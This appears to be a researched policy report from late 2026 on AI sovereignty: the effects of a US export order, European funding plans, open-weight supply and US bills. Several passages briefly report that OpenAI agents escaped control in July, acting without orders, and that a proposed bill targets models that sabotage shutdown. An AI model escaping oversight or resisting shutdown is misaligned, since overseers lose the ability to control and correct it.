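An order could stop cloud services much faster. Storing data in Europe or letting customers hold the encryption keys makes it harder for American authorities to read data held by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but neither measure keeps the service running if the provider has to switch it off. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from the rest of its network and has staff who live in the EU. But Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries, so it gives weaker legal protection than a service that a European company controls.

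S3NS, which Thales controls, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, offer that stronger protection using technology from Google and Microsoft respectively. The US government has less power over a French operator, but it could presumably still forbid Google or Microsoft to send updates, and a cloud that receives no security fixes soon becomes unsafe. Installations cut off from the provider's network would last longest after such a ban, although some analysts doubt that all of them are as isolated as the sellers claim.

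Whether a model's weights are open affects a country's dependence more than where the model runs. OpenAI for Countries had 18 partnerships under way in June 2026, and about half involved new data centres linked to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. The partner country gets local processing and a version of ChatGPT adapted to its needs, but it can't inspect or modify the underlying model. If OpenAI had to comply with an order like the one Anthropic received, a data centre in Abu Dhabi would be little help unless its owners could load another model. OpenAI can also change its plans without an order, as it did when it shelved its British Stargate project.

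Local suppliers don't fully remove dependence either. Sovereign Australia AI, a startup that wants to build a model on Australian data, relies on Nvidia's chips. Germany's Aleph Alpha, long seen as a potential national champion, agreed to be bought by the Canadian company Cohere. Both firms described the deal as a step towards sovereign AI, but any German ministry that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German would end up with a Canadian supplier.

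### Managing dependence instead of ending it

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them. A country that moves from a rented American cloud to its own Nvidia data centre still relies on an American company, though a different one. In some cases the new dependence may be harder to escape, especially if one supplier provides the chips, software and model. Critics call such offers "sovereignty washing". *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares AI with the history of national control over oil, adds that companies selling sovereignty get to define what it means.

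Nvidia reportedly earns around $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an AI conference in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own AI. But Meinhardt and colleagues see some value in the products sold as sovereign AI. Many of them keep public records inside the country, and some give local developers their first real access to powerful chips.

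The usual reply to the criticism is that sensible programmes never aimed to end dependence. James Landay, one of the brief's authors, says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that the task is "calibrating interdependence", which means choosing what to rely on others for while keeping access to the best models. CNAS draws much the same conclusion from its index, and points out that even the United States relies on chips made overseas.

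This is a reasonable aim, but the people recommending it are not neutral. Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Landay advises Google. That makes the brief's criticism of those companies more credible, and its advice to accept some dependence on American providers a little less credible. CNAS wants the United States to become the world's "sovereign partner of choice", so it too has a reason to prefer managed dependence to separation.

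Spreading work across Microsoft, Google and Amazon helps protect a government if one of them raises prices or has an outage, but not against an American export order, which could bind all three on the same day. Protection against such an order requires something it can't cut off, such as model weights already stored domestically or a supplier from another country. Chinese suppliers would qualify, but they bring the risk of a similar order from Beijing.

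A government therefore has to decide which services it could not do without, and accept a weaker model for those. Ticino could keep confidential translation on Apertus and rent a frontier model to help its programmers. If an order like June's cut off the frontier model, translation would continue, but the programmers would have to work without the model for a while.

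## Did the incidents push governments towards domestic AI?

The June cut-off gave governments outside the United States and China a strong argument for domestic AI, but they mostly used it to defend plans they already had. They first asked to get the American models back. By early December, Germany had set a target for new European frontier labs and EU leaders had held their first summit on AI, yet they had committed little new public money. The escape of OpenAI's agents did less to advance domestic AI, because it pushed officials towards oversight and slower development.

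### The G7 and "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France within days of the order. Europeans had long talked about an American "kill switch" as a hypothetical threat, and the order was a real example. Semafor reported that European leaders, including a prominent figure of the French far right, were united in calling for the continent's own frontier models.

At the summit, leaders talked mainly about access. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their service overnight, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to about 150 organisations in more than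 fifteen countries, including France, Germany and India. These organisations, in fields such as energy, water and health, could use the model to search their systems for security flaws. The order took away this means of defence, and more than 120 security specialists wrote to the US Commerce Department to contest it.

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked Washington for an exemption for Britain and was refused. Several delegations took this as a reason to negotiate together. They and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a "trusted partner" status for countries and companies. A diplomat cited in Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* said that, under one version, governments and national cybersecurity agencies would vet organisations in advance for security risks. Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist", but he proposed cooperation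 between democracies as the remedy. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz also wanted close coordination with Washington. The summit ended without an agreement.

With such a status, a French water company could have kept using Mythos 5 while Washington blocked hostile hackers from it. France would have been just as dependent on Washington, which would have decided who qualified and could have withdrawn the status at any time. 24tv.ua's *Этот указ Трампа напугал мир* pointed out that it was unclear whether the arrangement would help an ordinary startup that lost a tool overnight.

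The executives at the summit took positions that suited their businesses. Dario Amodei, whose customers had just lost two models, asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said the main question for other countries was who controlled their AI supply chain. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said dependence on a few American companies harmed his country's allies. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement less than two weeks after the summit, which presumably made the leaders less eager to settle the matter.

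### Plans that were older than the cut-off

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed the bloc's main programme for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The programme comprised the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, presented with a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy system. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not depend on others for the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

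The Commission had postponed the package several times, so work on it began even earlier. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the package's headline sums are mostly targets for total investment. The Commission hopes a smaller amount of public money will attract private investors, and much of that public money would have to come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

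The order therefore can't have caused any part of the package, though it probably made the package easier to defend. The European Parliament debated the package four days after the order, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told members that Europe must secure its digital independence, according to AK Europa (2026). Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) called the cut-off "yet another boost" for Europe's sovereignty agenda, which seems fair, since the agenda already had support.

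Germany had also started early. In March its digital ministry planned to at least quadruple the country's AI computing capacity between 2025 and 2030, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Germania vizează dublarea capacității centrelor de date*. The ministry also wanted Germany to host at least one "AI gigafactory", a very large data centre with European backing.

By May, the German innovation agency SPRIND had opened a €125 million contest for European labs that might one day rival OpenAI or DeepSeek. Up to ten teams can receive up to €3 million each in the first stage, up to six can receive €8 million each in the second, and up to three can receive €15.5 million each in the last. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro* reports that Jano Costard, who runs the contest, called the money only a first step. He hopes it will draw billions from private investors,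 and expects that European teams will need new technical approaches because they can't win by copying Anthropic or OpenAI.

The German government also set up an AI task force in June to coordinate projects scattered across several ministries, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor*. That sounds more like an administrative measure than a reaction to Washington, although the order may have given the task force more to do. Sovereign AI projects were also multiplying worldwide well before June.

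### From using AI in September to building it in November

European leaders played down the idea of building their own frontier models in September, which suggests the cut-off had not convinced them that they needed any. On 4 September, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI since July, advised the commissioners to worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about putting it to use, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*. A week earlier, a Commission expert had given the commissioners' senior staff a similar message. The expert's examples included rules that make it easier to test self-driving vehicles and a digital assistant that uses live data to advise farmers.

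Von der Leyen made the same argument in her annual speech to the European Parliament that month. She said Europe should be the one that benefits most from AI and need not worry too much about leading frontier model development. Merz had said much the same at a cabinet retreat in late August. According to mobiFlip's *KI-Offensive* (2026), he argued that many companies needed specialised, practical tools more than the most powerful models.

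The leaders had practical reasons for this. No European model could compete with the best American or Chinese ones, and customers were questioning Mistral's performance, according to mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026). Only 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland, so companies could gain a lot from existing models. The cut-off had also ended within three weeks, and by September it may have seemed less urgent than low productivity.

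Europe's model developers objected. A Mistral spokesperson told reporters that a retreat to applications would be a strategic mistake, since much of the value goes to whoever makes the underlying technology. Later in October, Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). The chief executive of DeepL, the German translation company, said Europe needed its own models.

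#### Germany's strategy

On 2 November the German government presented a plan for Germany to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. ot.gr reports that Germany wants to help create at least three European frontier labs by that year. It would also secure access to the world's leading models, working mainly with France and Canada. The state would act as an anchor customer, giving European suppliers early contracts and pilot projects to help them enter the market.

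Many of the plan's other targets concern the use of AI. By 2030, at least 80% of large companies and 55% of small and medium-sized ones should use AI, and 90% of federal agencies should run at least one AI application. Companies and agencies could meet all of these targets with American or Chinese models. The plan also provides for four times the AI data-centre capacity of 2025, the same increase as in the ministry's March target.

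The goal of having three frontier labs went further than Merz's position in August, but it has no budget of its own. The task force said its eighteen measures were not binding funding decisions, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Německo představilo ambiciózní plán*. SPRIND's contest comes closest to funding the goal, and it will end with at most three teams. A team that received the maximum at every stage would get €26.5 million, which would not pay for a frontier lab.

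#### Dublin, Brussels and Paris

The EU's 27 leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, with Mensch as one of two outside speakers. A preparatory note listed the fields in which Europe depended on foreign suppliers, including computing, semiconductors, cloud services and advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The note also raised the question of how public-sector demand could support a European AI market, which is close to the German idea of an anchor customer.

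Leaders called for more investment but did not decide on any. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that von der Leyen said Europe planned seven gigafactories and would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole. She promised a financing proposal. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the gigafactories had stalled because member states were still arguing over competitiveness spending in the next budget.

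On 30 November, von der Leyen and Snabe presented an industrial AI blueprint in Brussels. Von der Leyen's tone had changed since September. She admitted that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and said that "we need to speed up here". She warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others", as Yeni Şafak reports. Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

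The blueprint is still mostly about industry. It recommends ten initiatives for the Commission and companies, with steps for the next twelve months. They include AI for preventive health care and precision farming, and raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. More computing capacity in Europe would help a hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model as much as it would help a European frontier lab.

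Two days later, Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten gathered technology leaders in Paris. Mistral agreed to develop European computing capacity with ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in chipmaking machines. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML committed to large chip-design centres. Seven countries, including Germany, France and Poland, started a joint programme with companies to support startups, according to Head Topics' *Intelligence artificielle : L'Europe accélère sa souveraineté technologique* (2026), a summary of a report by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. The projects presented there totalled more than €3 billion. About eighty companies took part, so that sum can't be read as a government commitment, and some of the projects may have been planned for years.

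### Build, host or adopt?

Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that Europe relies too much on foreign AI. Mensch wants Europe to build its own frontier models and the computing capacity they need. He argues that it can't count on access to the strongest foreign models, because the United States and China could both restrict AI exports. He considers an industrial strategy that leaves the models to others a trap. Mensch blames Europe's weakness on a lack of capital and computing, not of talent, and thinks no country can solve the problem alone.

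Mensch runs Mistral, which would receive much of the support he asks for. Governments can pay for a European model but can't easily make companies prefer it, as Ecosia's move from Mistral to Chinese models shows. Mensch replied that Mistral doesn't need to lead every ranking, and said its newest model, Large 4, beat Chinese open-weight rivals in fields such as cybersecurity. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish company Legora, calls hopes of a competitive European frontier lab wishful thinking. Legora sells AI tools to law firms, so it gains from being free to use whichever model is best.

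#### Hosting frontier models

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI experts from MIT, Google DeepMind and other organisations, came out on 11 June, a day before the order, and became one of the most discussed papers of the year. In the scenario, a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest in AI, and by 2031 the Union is close to breaking up. The paper mainly proposes more computing capacity. It wants Europe to become the best place to build data centres, with special zones and lighter rules, provided that Europe has guaranteed access to the models and the sites fall under European law. *Europe 2031* therefore argues more for hosting frontier models in Europe than for building a European one.

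*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which an independent group of experts wrote between May and September, reaches a similar position. It treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial and considers both foreign models and a European one, but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

Such a guarantee would be hard to obtain. Anthropic had to obey the June order, so the promise would have to come from the US government, which would need a reason to keep it during a crisis. Europe might be able to provide that reason, because chipmakers around the world need ASML's machines. But threatening to withhold them would be a serious step against an ally, and the Netherlands would bear much of the cost.

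#### Leaving the race

Jo Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, makes the same objection to *Europe 2031*. He argues that data centres full of Nvidia chips running American models would make Europe more dependent and would still be subject to American law. He wants Europe to stop competing over frontier models and concentrate on spreading useful AI through the economy, together with other middle powers such as Canada and Japan. He compares the strongest models to a Ferrari, which is no help in reorganising transport in Paris. Last year's models impressed everyone, and he thinks they are still good enough for most work. Open-weight models could do that work without a foreign company's permission.

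In September, EU leaders wanted European companies to build on foreign models, including closed ones that Washington can withdraw. Caudron goes further and treats that dependence as part of the problem, so the June order supports his position more than theirs.

Caudron is probably right about translation, customer service and most office work. He is less convincing about security, because defenders' needs depend on what attackers have. The organisations that lost Mythos 5 in June would not have settled for an older model if criminals had a newer one. He also says Europe need not fear being left behind, because no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order. That risk might deter a government, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, which acted without anyone's orders.

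His plan also depends on other people continuing to train and publish strong models. Germany's plan promises access to foreign models, support for European labs and specialised industrial AI instead of choosing among them. That is a sensible hedge if there is money for all three. If there isn't, the government will probably favour adoption, because a ministry can buy an AI service this year and building a frontier lab might take until 2030.

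### Which incident mattered more?

Officials seldom tied a decision to a single event, and most decisions with a clear public budget came before the incidents or drew on older funds.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Main reason officials gave | Public money attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRIND's contest for frontier labs | By May | Strong global competition | €125 million |
| EU sovereignty package | 3 June | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Mostly investment targets; much depends on the next EU budget |
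| German research spending | August | Independence from Washington, Beijing and Silicon Valley | 60% more in 2027, from a fund created in 2025 |
| German AI strategy | 2 November | Catching up with the United States and China | No binding decision |
| EU industrial AI blueprint | 30 November | Productivity, and the risk that others control access | Recommendations only |
| Paris projects | 2 December | Dependence on the United States and China | An unclear share of more than €3 billion |

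Germany's increase in research spending is the clearest example of new funding after June, though it covers several technologies besides AI. Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil said that Silicon Valley technologists, with what he called their dangerous ideology, should not determine the future of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *Germany must strive for independence from the US and China*. Neither incident created his worry about who holds power over AI.

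The cut-off had a more visible effect on what leaders said. Von der Leyen's warning in November that others would "decide what we get" describes what happened in June almost exactly, though she had made a similar argument before the order. Mensch's case for European models also relies on the risk of export controls, which is much easier to take seriously now that Washington has imposed them. The order probably helped keep frontier models on the agenda after the Commission had started dropping them, but it had not led governments to pay for any by December.

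The July escape led officials to propose remedies that do not require a European model. In September, von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). On her way into the Dublin meeting, she raised the danger of AI escaping control. There, the leaders discussed safety with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI. António Costa, who chairs the summits, then asked for clear supervision and for international standards through bodies such as the G7 and the United Nations. A government that fears losing control of powerful AI may even hesitate to fund another lab that builds it.

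Public budgets also change slowly, so a lack of new money by December doesn't prove the cut-off had no effect. The EU's next long-term budget begins in 2028, and governments were still negotiating it when Washington sent its order. EU leaders will discuss AI again at Alden Biesen in Belgium on 5 February 2027, and von der Leyen's financing proposal should show by then whether they will pay for European models or mainly for the use of foreign ones.

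## Will the United States and China keep allowing powerful open weights?

A government that builds on other people's open models, as Caudron wants Europe to do, needs their developers to keep publishing. By early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had banned publication. American officials considered harsh measures against Chinese open-weight models in July but set them aside, and Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access but announced none. Developers' commercial choices and American limits on chips for Chinese labs are probably bigger threats to the supply of open models.

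### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

Training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express, so a company that gives one away usually expects to earn the money back elsewhere. Nvidia earns it from the chips that run open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

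Amazon can make the same calculation about its cloud. Few customers own machines that can run Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights, so many will rent them from Amazon. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a free model costs it few sales and may take some from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Mistral publish some models and sell access to others. OpenAI's gpt-oss gave developers an American model they could run locally, while OpenAI kept charging for its flagship.

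Chinese labs have another reason to publish weights, which is to reach customers who don't trust them. An American bank that would never send customer records to a server in Beijing might run Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its own data centre. Most of these customers pay Moonshot nothing, though larger firms that resell the model must sign a separate agreement under its licence.

Publishing also has a cost for the developer, because any company with servers can offer an open model. Competition among these hosts, which did not pay for the training, pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. A chipmaker or cloud company can tolerate these low prices more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai, which depend more on selling access to their models.

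Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest clouds, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights, though by this logic it should have been among the last to close its best model. According to TecAdmin (2026), Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Alibaba can therefore heavily undercut the American labs without publishing weights, which weakens one of the usual reasons to publish them. It also kept earlier Max models closed, so this launch doesn't prove that it is abandoning open releases. Its decision about the smaller Qwen4 models will be better evidence.

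The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are voluntary one-offs that nobody can plan around. Labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and other security threats. The institute proposes giving them that protection in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

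A schedule would give customers something that today's licences don't. But each release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the lab's own business. The institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. A lab that doesn't much need the antitrust protection could also decline the deal.

### Washington's plan to restrict Chinese models

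Parts of the Trump administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models even before Kimi K3, according to an Axios report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). K3's release in mid-July revived the effort. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the model's abilities caused American technology shares to fall.

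On 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and suggested that it had also evaded export curbs on Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that week. *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's export control office was formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese firms over the chips. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account.

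The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public for three days in June and brought it back on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 about two weeks later. Through ordinary accounts, Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access. That is too little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but enough to collect examples for the final stage of training, which shapes how a model reasons and answers. Even if Kratsios is right, Moonshot must have built most of K3's ability without Fable. Copying from older Claude models is harder to rule out, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of it earlier in the year. China rejects the claim that its developers distil unfairly.

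The New York Times reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating what to do. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

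Each measure would have hurt different people. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what others may sell to a listed company, so it would have made American technology harder for Moonshot to buy, but would not by itself have stopped a startup in Ohio from running K3. Treasury sanctions generally forbid Americans to deal with the target, so an American firm that needed a commercial agreement with Moonshot could not have signed one. The cloud ban would have affected the most users if it had covered hosting, because many of them rent Chinese models from American hosts. None of these measures could delete copies already downloaded. Semafor's technology editor argued that the US "can't stop software at the border" and should harden its defences.

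Two groups of companies lobbied against restrictions. On 22 July, 179 startups told the administration that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence", and two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their open letter. David Sacks, whom the president still listened to, said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Anthropic declined to comment, though Dario Amodei had already denied wanting a ban on open weights.

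The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Lobbying may be only part of the explanation. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing had warned it would respond to any penalties with its own, and that industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Zhou found that by mid-October, after the visit, the U.S. government had still not put the Chinese labs on the Entity List over distillation.

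#### Chips and distillation defences

The United States can reduce the supply of Chinese open weights indirectly, by restricting Chinese labs' access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in both parties to add tougher chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. With fewer good chips, Chinese labs would release their next models later, or release weaker ones.

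The closed labs are also making their models harder to copy. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October, which it said cut the written reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. Anthropic admitted that the defences cost it revenue and might disrupt legitimate customers. If Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, their models should fall further behind in 2027. If they keep pace, July's accusations will look exaggerated.

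### Bills in Congress

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to that month's escape by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill aimed at American labs. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

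According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover a company only if it runs an AI system itself, offers it to outsiders through an API or hosted service, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The computing used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A lab that only published weights would therefore fall outside the bill. If Ergo earned enough to be covered, Amazon could obey an order by stopping the model on its own servers. A hospital's own copy would keep working, and a small hosting firm could go on selling access.

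The bill might increase demand for open weights abroad, because it would give Washington a regular legal way to cut off a closed model. But foreign customers would have more protection than they had in June. The government would need a specific trigger, such as a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down, or unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Its order would have to be proportionate, and the developer could later go to court, though the service would stay off while the developer appealed to the secretary or waited for a judge.

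The escape that inspired the bill might not have triggered its emergency powers, because they mostly concern behaviour outside controlled tests. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that under the bill companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety.

A US power to block models before release could apply to open weights, which are hard to block once published. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted this power in September, along with a duty of care for AI firms and a clause overriding state AI laws. Washington could enforce a block against Meta or Amazon, but Moonshot could still publish from Beijing. A strict American rule could leave foreign buyers more dependent on Chinese models than they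 are now.

#### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August to promote American open models. It would have the Commerce Department find out what keeps people from adopting them and help remove the obstacles. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering their cost, performance, censorship and data security, and whether they could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Only models from US developers would qualify for support, so Mistral's would not.

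A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, according to Congressman Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). It appears to have gone no further, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as still in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so Evans would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control. The bill bans nothing, though Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accused it of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

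#### Limits on government purchases

Two other proposals would restrict what the government buys. Zhou describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Zhou's newsletter wrongly calls Trump a former president, so the details are worth checking against the bills.

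The Senate's version also covers models substantially derived from the banned ones through further training or distillation. The Pentagon presumably could not use Composer 2, because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5. Such a rule would affect American companies that hold their own copies of Chinese weights. Their copies would still work, but a software firm that sells to the armed forces might have to rebuild its product on another model.

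### Beijing's talks with its own labs

In early July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. Three people familiar with the talks said the commerce ministry had spent the previous month consulting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials asked whether the limits should cover open-weight as well as closed models, and discussed the companies' unreleased models. They also considered making the theft or unauthorised disclosure of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may invest in AI startups, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*, which retells the Reuters story.

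The officials had reasons much like Washington's. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) also reports that they wanted to keep control of advanced technology and worried that Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in software that China relies on. Beijing had already intervened in April, when it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders. A month later it tightened its scrutiny of overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

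So far the talks have produced no announced rule. Moonshot released K3 within two weeks of the Reuters report, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. In September udn's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (2026) still said officials were considering the limits. Global Times praised China's open approach that month, but a state newspaper would probably defend the current policy even if officials planned to change it.

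Alibaba attended the talks and kept Qwen4-Max closed four months later. Officials might have asked for that, but the commercial reasons would explain it just as well. Beijing could also let labs publish models some months after selling access to better ones. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a policy from an ordinary lag.

Beijing would lose influence abroad by closing its models. Egypt, Thailand and others have built national models on Qwen, and programmers around the world have adopted Chinese weights. China has not gained this influence through its chatbot apps. Officials will probably be more willing to give it up as the models get better at hacking, since anyone could use a published model to attack Chinese systems too.

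### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is somewhat more lenient towards open models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers may skip the documentation if they release the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The other two requirements still apply.

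Models with restrictive licences don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some users to sign a separate commercial agreement, so Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions, so Ergo might qualify, depending on the details of its acceptable-use policy.

Very large models also lose the exemption, whatever their licence. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations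 by this estimate, which is below the threshold. It would have crossed the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. For models like Beam, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, only that fraction counts.

The strongest open-weight models probably exceed the threshold, so the exemption mostly helps projects like Apertus. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and ask them to withdraw a model, though withdrawing open weights would only stop new downloads from the developer. A developer can also avoid the European rules by excluding Europeans from its license. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in 2025, gave EU-based companies no rights to its multimodal models, which can read both text and images. Ticino could test Llama Scout, one of those models, because Switzerland is outside the EU.

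### If the next release never comes

A company that replaces an American API with its own copy of an open model can still lose access to future models through a foreign government's decision, but it keeps the one it has. In June, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. If Beijing barred Moonshot from publishing K3's successor, a company with its own copy of K3 could keep using it but would gradually fall behind.

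How quickly this matters depends on the work. In Amazon's software test, Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as its predecessor, so a programming team that kept using a model as good as Opus 4.8 would soon be far behind competitors with newer models. A canton that translates tax notices would hardly be affected for years, but a security team would fall behind the attackers.

A company that rents an open model from a hosting company doesn't have its own copy. If Washington stopped American clouds from hosting Chinese models, the company would have to move to a host in another country or download the weights while they were still available. Either would be far less work than replacing a closed model, but the company has to prepare in advance.

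A country that keeps its own training material can also switch base models more easily. Indonesia's programme could fine-tune Ergo or a Mistral model on the same Indonesian text it used with Llama. It would need to pay for the computing and repeat its tests, but not collect the text again. By December 2026, both American and Chinese developers offered strong open models, so one government's ban would not have ended the supply. If the supply from both countries stopped, Mistral would be the main remaining source, and Ecosia had already stopped using Mistral because its models weren't good enough.

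## Did funders follow, and can their money build an alternative to a frontier lab?

Users of open models can keep the copies they have, but developing new models takes funding. Investors put billions of dollars into open-weight developers in the second half of 2026. However, they had begun negotiating the largest European deal before the June cut-off, and they kept buying shares in OpenAI. The new money can pay for good open models that trail the frontier, but it is far less than the frontier labs and their cloud partners spend.

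### Venture money for open developers

On 8 September Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) from a group led by Samsung. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed, and values the company at more than €21 billion, including the new money. That is nearly double its 2025 value. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) links the company's prospects to European governments' fear of depending on American and Chinese AI, a fear that the June order made worse.

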